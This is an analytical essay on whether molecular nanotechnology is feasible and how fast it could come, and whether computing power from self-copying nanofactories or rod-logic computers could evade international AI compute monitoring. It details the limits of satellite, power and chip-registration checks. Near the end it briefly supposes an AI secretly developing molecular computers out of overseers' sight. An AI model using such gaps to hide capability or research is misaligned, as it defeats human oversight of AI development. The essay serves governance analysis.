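Cowie and colleagues report success rates but no speed, and taking a new image after every attempt is slow. Hydrogen lithography has better speed figures. In *Pico Perfect Placement*, Wolkow writes that building at the atomic scale has typically taken hundreds of seconds per atom, or roughly ten atoms an hour. Most of the delay comes from creep, the tip's slow drift after the operator stops moving it. Wolkow, who works at the University of Alberta and the company Quantum Silicon, has developed a positioner that returns to the same place within one picometre. He says it cuts the time to a millisecond per atom, or 3.6 million atoms an hour, and promises a commercial machine within a year. He does not say how many atoms his group has placed in an hour, so the higher figure is best read as the rate the positioner allows.

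Drexler's target in *Nanosystems* was more than a million operations per second for each device. The table shows how long one device would take to build each object at these three speeds, placing one atom at a time. The times for the last two objects are based on the density of solid diamond.

| Object | Atoms | Ten atoms an hour | One atom a millisecond | A million atoms a second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
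| Rod-logic gate | 2,800 | 12 days | 3 seconds | 0.003 seconds |
| Lock for the hinged-bar computer | 120,695 | 1.4 years | 2 minutes | 0.1 seconds |
| Drexler's assembler arm | 4 million | 46 years | 67 minutes | 4 seconds |
| Million-gate rod-logic computer | 1.1 × 10^10 | 130,000 years | 130 days | 3 hours |
| One cubic centimetre of hardware | 1.8 × 10^23 | 2 × 10^18 years | 6 × 10^12 years | 6 × 10^9 years |

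Microscopes could therefore make samples and perhaps a first assembler, but never useful quantities of hardware. Randall and Kalinin write in *Ready for Atomically Precise Manufacturing & Electron Microscopy* that Zyvex, an American company, plans to increase its output by shrinking scanning microscopes onto chips. Even a billion microscopes, each placing an atom every millisecond, would need more than 5,000 years to build the cubic centimetre.

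Only machines that build more machines would change this. At Drexler's target speed, about two trillion devices could make the cubic centimetre in a day. He calculated that a production system could double its own equipment in less than 10^4 seconds (just under three hours). Starting from one device, 41 doublings would produce two trillion in less than five days. This arithmetic is the main reason to think nanofactories could spread abruptly. It depends on an assembler that nobody has made, and Rintamaki considers even Drexler's design for the arm poorly understood.

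### Starting from DNA and proteins

Chemists already make huge numbers of identical molecules by letting them assemble themselves in a flask. In DNA origami, short strands of DNA fold a long one into a planned shape, such as a box or a sphere. One team used a folded DNA device to attack tumours in mice. A British group made a molecular arm, driven by changes in acidity, that picks up another molecule, moves it to a new position and releases it.

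This solves the problem of numbers but gives up the stiffness that Drexler's designs rely on. Soft molecules in water move at random, so each step succeeds only some of the time. A system made from them must repair and recycle its parts, as a cell does. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* does not count DNA origami or scanning microscopes as atomically precise manufacturing, because neither can build large objects according to a program.

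Drexler's early plan, like Yudkowsky's later scenario, started with biological machines and used them to build stiffer ones. The first generation could be made cheaply in bulk, but it is less clear how a floppy protein arm would carry out reactions that are already difficult for a rigid, computer-controlled microscope.

### The dispute over feasibility

The best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the carbon molecules called buckyballs. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he argued that an assembler would have to control every atom around a reaction, and that its manipulators, or "fat fingers", would be too big to all fit. He also argued that they would be sticky, because an atom bonded to a manipulator would not come off where the operator wanted.

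Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His tools would hold one reactive group by an ordinary bond, and the shape and energy of the reaction would control what happened next. Smalley then argued that this kind of control requires something very much like an enzyme, and that enzymes work in water, where most of the materials Drexler wanted could not be made. Their last exchange appeared in 2003 in the chemistry magazine C&EN as *Drexler Smalley Debate*, in which Drexler accuses Smalley of a "straw-man attack". Rintamaki thinks that Drexler won the argument but that almost all the funding went to the kind of nanoscale chemistry Smalley favoured. For years afterwards, many scientists treated molecular manufacturing as pseudoscience.

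The US National Research Council reviewed the idea in 2006 and concluded that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency of such manufacturing. It recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

CBN's experiments now answer part of Smalley's objection. *Mechanosynthesis*, a 2026 article written for people who hope the technology will one day revive frozen patients, concludes that sticky and fat fingers "have proved to be design problems" in these systems. Those readers have a stake in the answer, but the data support the conclusion. A tool carried carbon to a chosen place and released it more than nine times out of ten, without water or enzymes. It is still unclear how far this chemistry extends, because CBN has worked with only a few reactions on one kind of surface. *Mechanosynthesis* lists reloadable tools, parallel operation and confirmation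 by other laboratories among the remaining steps.

A computational physicist made a different criticism in 2023, after reading the research on diamond-based designs. Freitas and Merkle had set up the Nanofactory Collaboration in the early 2000s. They planned to have mechanosynthesis working on a large scale by 2023 and to sell nanofactories by 2030, but nearly all of the project's output was theory.

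One of its papers simulated a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. The tool failed to release the pair in four out of five attempts. In a later paper's more detailed simulation, the tool released the pair every time. Two such tools would also fuse if they touched, which would be a serious problem in a factory full of them.

Nobody found out which simulation was right. The project's one experimental team, under Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent ten months trying to image a diamond surface. It got only a few blurred pictures and switched to silicon. The physicist guessed that nanofactories were at least sixty years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all.

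Part of this is already out of date, because a carbon pair has now been placed, which was one of the steps the field had failed to achieve. Freitas and Merkle co-authored the CBN papers. But they used silicon, as Moriarty had done, and the first carbon pair came about two decades after the first calculations. Earlier forecasts were even worse. In 1995 Drexler roughly estimated 2015, and in 1999 Yudkowsky guessed 2010 at the latest.

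Believers in the technology often point to the number of possible designs. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* argues that a proof of impossibility would have to rule out Drexler's machines and everything similar to them. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats a calculation of Drexler's for a machine with five subsystems. If engineers have ten independent options for each subsystem, and each option has a 50% chance of working, the chance that all ten fail for a given subsystem is 0.5^10, or about 0.1%. The chance that the machine is impossible is then about 0.5%.

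The calculation's weak point is its assumption that the options are independent. If all ten kinds of motor need the same unreliable reaction, they will fail together. The calculation also doesn't estimate how long it takes to find the option that works. Even so, there is more agreement about what is possible than the tone of the dispute suggests. The physicist gave diamond-based nanofactories at most a 10% chance of being feasible, but was more than 95% confident that some self-copying machine more impressive than bacteria is possible.

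### Faults that do not show

In *Nanosystems*, Drexler assumed that a single misplaced atom would disable the mechanism containing it. Yudkowsky (2000), in *Nanodebugging*, called this seemingly cautious assumption "vastly optimistic". As a programmer, he would have been delighted if every error caused an immediate crash. He instead expected a misplaced atom to make a mechanism produce slightly wrong parts, which would then damage other mechanisms or cause them to make mistakes.

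He worried most about a fault that spreads like a prion, a misfolded protein that makes other proteins misfold. A defective rod in a nanofactory might cause the factory to make more rods with the same defect. He knew of no way to read the positions of atoms inside a finished structure, so engineers would struggle to trace the cause from a few outside measurements, while radiation kept adding new faults. He concluded that designers would need machines that fail reliably, so that any error too small for a checking mechanism to detect would also be too small to matter.

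CBN's method avoids some of this, because the team can inspect the surface with the microscope after every reaction. But the microscope shows only the surface, so the next layer would hide any mistake the team missed. Inspection after every reaction would also be too slow for a device making a million placements a second.

The criticism applies more strongly to the factory than to the computers it would make. A computer made of many small identical processors can test each one on problems with known answers and switch off those that get them wrong, but a factory has no equally simple test for a part that looks right and wears out early. Debugging could therefore take much of the time between the first assembler and a factory that can safely copy itself.

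### How far AI could shorten the path

The slow progress since 1992 is weak evidence about what thousands of AI researchers with a large budget could achieve, because hardly anyone was trying and the project had only one experimental team. Someone who replied to the physicist's review made this point, and said the useful question was whether a million superintelligences could develop the technology within a few years. They guessed that the chance was about 50%, but admitted that the number had no real basis.

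AI already helps with some of the tedious work. Moriarty said he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck to the microscope's tip. Wolkow reports that AI can now prepare probes and remove defects automatically. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) describes a system at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that manipulates individual molecules to build materials with atomic precision. Programs like these can run many microscopes at once, day and night. Protein-folding programs such as AlphaFold 2 also help with the biological route.

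Simulation would help most if AI could design the whole machine first and build it once. Engineers can model large, stiff parts with little computation because they don't need to follow every electron. Chemical reactions are much harder to simulate. For some of the most accurate methods, the computation needed grows with the seventh power of the system's size, so a million times more computing power would let chemists simulate a system only about seven times larger. Faster methods, whose computation grows with the cube, would let them simulate one a hundred times larger, but the errors in those methods can be larger than the energy differences that decide which bond breaks.

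CBN's results show that calculation can guide tool design, but that experiments are still needed when the calculated values are close. Cowie and colleagues calculated that the carbon pair's bond to the tool had a strength of 5.200 eV and its bond to the silicon 5.139 eV. By these figures, the silicon bond should break first and leave the carbon on the tool, but in the experiments the tool's bond nearly always broke instead. The two strengths differed by only about 1%, too little for the calculation to show reliably which bond would break. When Blue and colleagues replaced the tool's germanium with carbon, the calculated strength of its bond to the carbon pair rose to 5.488 eV, and the new tool behaved as they had hoped.

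The founder of a molecular nanotechnology company argued in an online debate that no amount of intelligence could replace laboratory experiments on mechanosynthesis. Protein-folding programs learned from a large collection of measured structures, and nothing comparable exists for mechanosynthesis. The founder expected years of laboratory work whether people or machines did the thinking.

An opponent imagined 10,000 of the best engineers thinking for a billion years, with limited computing power and practically no experiments, and gave them perhaps a 40% chance of success. The founder compared this to spending a billion years trying to deduce how many fingers someone is holding behind their back. That comparison is too strong, because the laws of quantum mechanics are known, while no law determines the number of hidden fingers. But when the available calculations can't determine the answer,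 measurement is often the quickest way to find it.

Experiments also take a minimum amount of time. Barrera and colleagues heated each silicon sample for several hours before using it, and chemists have to synthesize every new tool molecule. An AI could run more experiments in parallel, but people or robots would first have to build many more microscopes. Later milestones will need instruments that do not exist yet, such as one that can test a motor a few nanometres wide.

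A superhuman AI would probably need years to get from today's experiments to a working nanofactory, rather than the days or weeks that the most sudden takeoff scenarios require. The estimate is uncertain because nobody knows how many rounds of design and testing remain. The redesigned silicon tool suggests that some problems may need only one or two rounds.

### If superhuman AI comes first

Superhuman AI will probably exist before any nanofactory does, so dense hardware would extend an existing lead rather than create the first superintelligence. How much it extended the lead would depend on how long the nanofactory took to build. If the world's raw computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, then after five years of work on a nanofactory the world would have about 120 times as much conventional computing power as today, and rivals would probably have superhuman AI of their own. The first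 molecular computers might also be worse than silicon, since early versions of a technology are often worse than the established alternative.

The final stage could still be abrupt. Engineers might make slow progress on the assembler and its faults for years, with almost no effect on the supply of computing power. Once a factory could copy itself reliably, the supply could grow a trillionfold in a few weeks, even if each doubling took ten times as long as Drexler calculated. An AI that already had good software could use the new hardware as soon as it was ready.

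## Whether the growth in computing power would be visible

A nanofactory that copied itself could multiply its owner's computing power within weeks. Governments and rivals could respond only if they noticed the factory, or the computers it made, almost at once. Growth in AI computing is easy to notice today because it takes so much land, electricity and money.

### The present build-out

As of mid-2026, AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, which Epoch AI compares with the peak demand of New York State. According to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, data centres of all kinds used 485 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025 and will use about 950 in 2030. Consumption by data centres built for AI grew by 50% in 2025.

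Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites using satellite images and permits, and estimates that they hold 44% of the world's AI computing power. The largest go from empty land to operation in less than two years. Since 2024, the record for electrical power at one site has doubled every ten months, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. These rates imply that computing capacity per watt improved by about 43% a year, close to the 40% that Epoch AI estimates for AI hardware in general.

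The spending is just as visible. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expects that to rise by 75% in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world invests in oil and gas production. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, about twice as much as a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. The company expects about $130 billion in the following quarter, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026).

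### What outsiders can observe

Chip sales give a rough estimate of total power demand. Epoch AI multiplies the number of chips sold by the maximum power of each type, then by 2.5 to allow for cooling, networking and other equipment. Sales records can also show who has the chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how to verify and enforce AI agreements, reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them.

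Chip production is easier to track because few companies can do it. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits.

Electricity use and heat can reveal where the chips are. Data centres draw nearly the same power day and night, unlike most commercial buildings, and all of that power leaves as heat. A 10-megawatt site holds about 10,000 H100s, an older NVIDIA chip used as a unit of AI computing power. The site needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look out of place on a building that small. One program that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test but missed all four smaller ones.

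A 1-megawatt site can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A 100-kilowatt site fits in a 12-metre shipping container, and millions of ordinary businesses each use a similar amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that detection gets much harder below 10 megawatts, though they take that figure from a single study and note that intelligence agencies may do better.

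Even at a large site, someone who tracked only electricity could miss most of the growth in computing power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* uses satellite images, cooling equipment and regulatory filings to estimate that a Google site in Nebraska has 237 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to 199,000 H100s. Epoch AI projects that by late 2028 the site's computing capacity will grow 4.5-fold while its power grows only 1.7-fold, because Google will install more efficient chips.

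### What an agreement would count

Proposals for monitoring computing power mostly rely on counting chips. The most detailed is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI. The treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition that bans large training runs and tracks the hardware that could carry them out.

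Under the treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues, owners would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s, or 1.58 × 10^16 sixteen-bit FLOP/s, and keep it in a monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and draw about 11 kilowatts. Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly because a cluster of that size would need about two years to perform 10^24 FLOP, the level above which the treaty would ban training. Two of NVIDIA's Rubin chips would already exceed the registration threshold at four-bit precision.

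The threshold is far below the size that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues rate satellite images and power monitoring as very useful for checking other countries' clusters of 10,000 H100s or more, but give them no role for clusters of 100. For small clusters they rely on sales records, mandatory reporting and whistleblowers.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, also treat satellite images as a supplement. They consider projects that use thousands of chips for months, and propose six main ways of checking them:

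- security features inside the chips
- devices that read the traffic between chips
- sensors that measure power use and other physical signals
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The chip features and attached devices can show what a known machine is doing, but much of this technology does not exist yet or still needs testing. Inspectors also have to know where a machine is before they can attach anything to it.

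### The work of a gigawatt

At 10^13 operations per joule, a gigawatt of current chips performs 10^22 operations per second. That equals about 2.5 million H100s under the draft treaty's formula, which counts a four-bit operation as a quarter of a sixteen-bit one. The table shows how much power other hardware would need for the same work, using the efficiency figures given earlier.

| Hardware | Power for 10^22 operations per second | What would show from outside |
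|---|---|---|
| Current chips | 1 gigawatt | a vast building site, transmission lines, substations and cooling plant |
| Best possible conventional silicon | 2 megawatts | chillers like those of a large commercial building |
| Rod logic | 1 megawatt | chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| Landauer-based ceiling | 330 watts | nothing distinctive, since one H100 draws 700 watts |
| Links and rotary joints | 8 watts | nothing distinctive, since an LED bulb draws about as much |

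Nobody could overlook a gigawatt AI data centre for long. Going by a comparison in Epoch AI's November 2025 newsletter, a gigawatt is about 3% of Britain's average electricity use. The newsletter also estimates that a data centre of that size typically costs $29 billion.

The rod-logic computer would occupy about ten cubic centimetres if Drexler's cooling worked, but its chillers would be as large as those of any other 1-megawatt site because they would have to remove the same amount of heat. Greater density therefore does little to hide a given amount of computing, which becomes harder to see only if it uses less energy. AI servers became eleven times as power-dense between 2020 and 2025, according to the IEA, and by 2027 a rack the size of a large refrigerator could draw as much power as 65 households. Yet data centres have become more conspicuous since 2020.

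These comparisons depend on designs that nobody has built. If the critic of rod logic is right about friction, a general-purpose rod-logic computer would need between 100 megawatts and a gigawatt, which would make it about as visible as a large data centre is now. The hinged-bar computer has more room for error. It would need about 2 kilowatts with the energy losses of the best microscope springs, and 22 kilowatts with losses ten times as high. Both are well below the power use that would make a building stand out.

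Monitors could estimate a building's power use by measuring its heat, but to work out how much computing it does, they would also need to know the hardware's efficiency. A 10-megawatt site could perform 10^20 operations per second with current chips and 3 × 10^26 at the Landauer-based ceiling, which is roughly a thousand times what all the world's AI chips could do at current efficiency. Reversible computers have no known upper limit on operations per joule, so even with a precise heat measurement, monitors could not put a firm upper limit on the computing inside.

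The draft treaty would also need new definitions. It describes AI chips as "specialized integrated circuits", which would not cover a computer made of sliding rods, although the treaty's technical body could propose a change. A threshold in operations per second could apply to any kind of hardware. But if one rod-logic instruction does the work of one FLOP, a rod-logic computer at the 16-H100 threshold would draw 1.6 watts and could be a quarter of a millimetre wide. It would lack the server racks and cooling equipment that allow an inspector to recognise a data centre.

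### Signs of production

Someone would have to make such computers before using them, and production might be much easier to notice than the computers themselves. Koopmanschap and Barten make this argument about ordinary chips. They think a secret factory for leading AI chips is infeasible today because it would have to be so large and complex. Even if simpler factories became good enough, they expect these would still be larger and easier to find than the computers that monitors were looking for.

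This reasonably extends to the early stages of molecular manufacturing. Researchers already publish their mechanosynthesis results. A serious programme to build a nanofactory would have to buy or make many more scanning microscopes and hire people who could run them. It would probably spend years producing parts that often failed. Suppliers and any early customers would also know about the work.

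These signs would show that a programme existed but might be little help in judging how close it was to success, since a laboratory looks much the same whether or not its assembler is about to work. The comparison with chip factories also no longer holds once a nanofactory can copy itself. A chip factory is conspicuous because it is huge and depends on equipment from a handful of companies, while the nanofactory in Yudkowsky's story is small and supplies itself. If Hanson is right that real factories never become so self-sufficient, the owner's purchases would still leave records.

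Scher and colleagues' draft would also restrict research on new ways of making AI chips and on more efficient chip designs, partly because a data centre that needs less electricity is easier to conceal. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check such limits. However, a ban on better AI chips might not cover basic chemistry with carbon and silicon until someone tried to make a computer with it.

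Checking what research is being done depends heavily on the people doing it. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and follow where they work. If an AI developed molecular computers unaided, governments would lose most of these witnesses. The AI's data centre would probably still be visible, but governments could not tell from its electricity use that it was designing a nanofactory. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that an existing one is not doing dangerous research.

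Even this AI would leave signs of laboratory work unless it could get nearly everything right by calculation, which CBN's results make unlikely.

The amount of warning needed depends on how fast computing power grows afterwards. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two rival countries that agree to pause AI development. If their computing power keeps growing during the pause, a country that secretly resumes work can catch up with the paused frontier sooner, which leaves the other less time to respond. In one worked example, both countries have reason to keep the agreement for 18.9 months. Cheaper monitoring and verified safety research by both sides would extend this period. The exact numbers depend on the example, but the same reasoning implies that a nanofactory able to multiply computing power within weeks could leave almost no time to respond.

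### Better software on the same chips

Better software adds capability without any construction. A company that finds a more efficient training method can use it on chips it already owns, with no extra heat. If better algorithms keep cutting the computing needed for a given ability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, their threshold would have to fall from 16 H100s to about five after one year, and to less than one after three.

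Some improvements also arrive all at once. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed 7.2-fold, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. The parties to a treaty that restricted only hardware might get little warning of another such discovery.

Software progress could therefore undermine monitoring well before molecular computers exist. At the recent rate, it would match rod logic's thousandfold advantage over current chips in a little more than six years. If chips also keep improving by 40% a year, the power needed for a given level of AI will fall about 4.2-fold annually. An ability that takes a gigawatt today would take 10 megawatts in just over three years, and a site using that much power is about the smallest that satellites can reliably find.

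The leading developers are likely to remain visible for longer, because they have used their efficiency gains to build more capable systems and serve more people. The IEA reports that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year, yet total electricity use by AI data centres keeps rising. A growing number of smaller developers can match what the leaders did a few years earlier, and this group becomes harder to see.

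When AI improves through software, inspectors who know where the chips are can still ask what is running on them and test the resulting models. But a molecular computer made outside the chip industry might never appear in any register, so inspectors would first have to learn that it existed.
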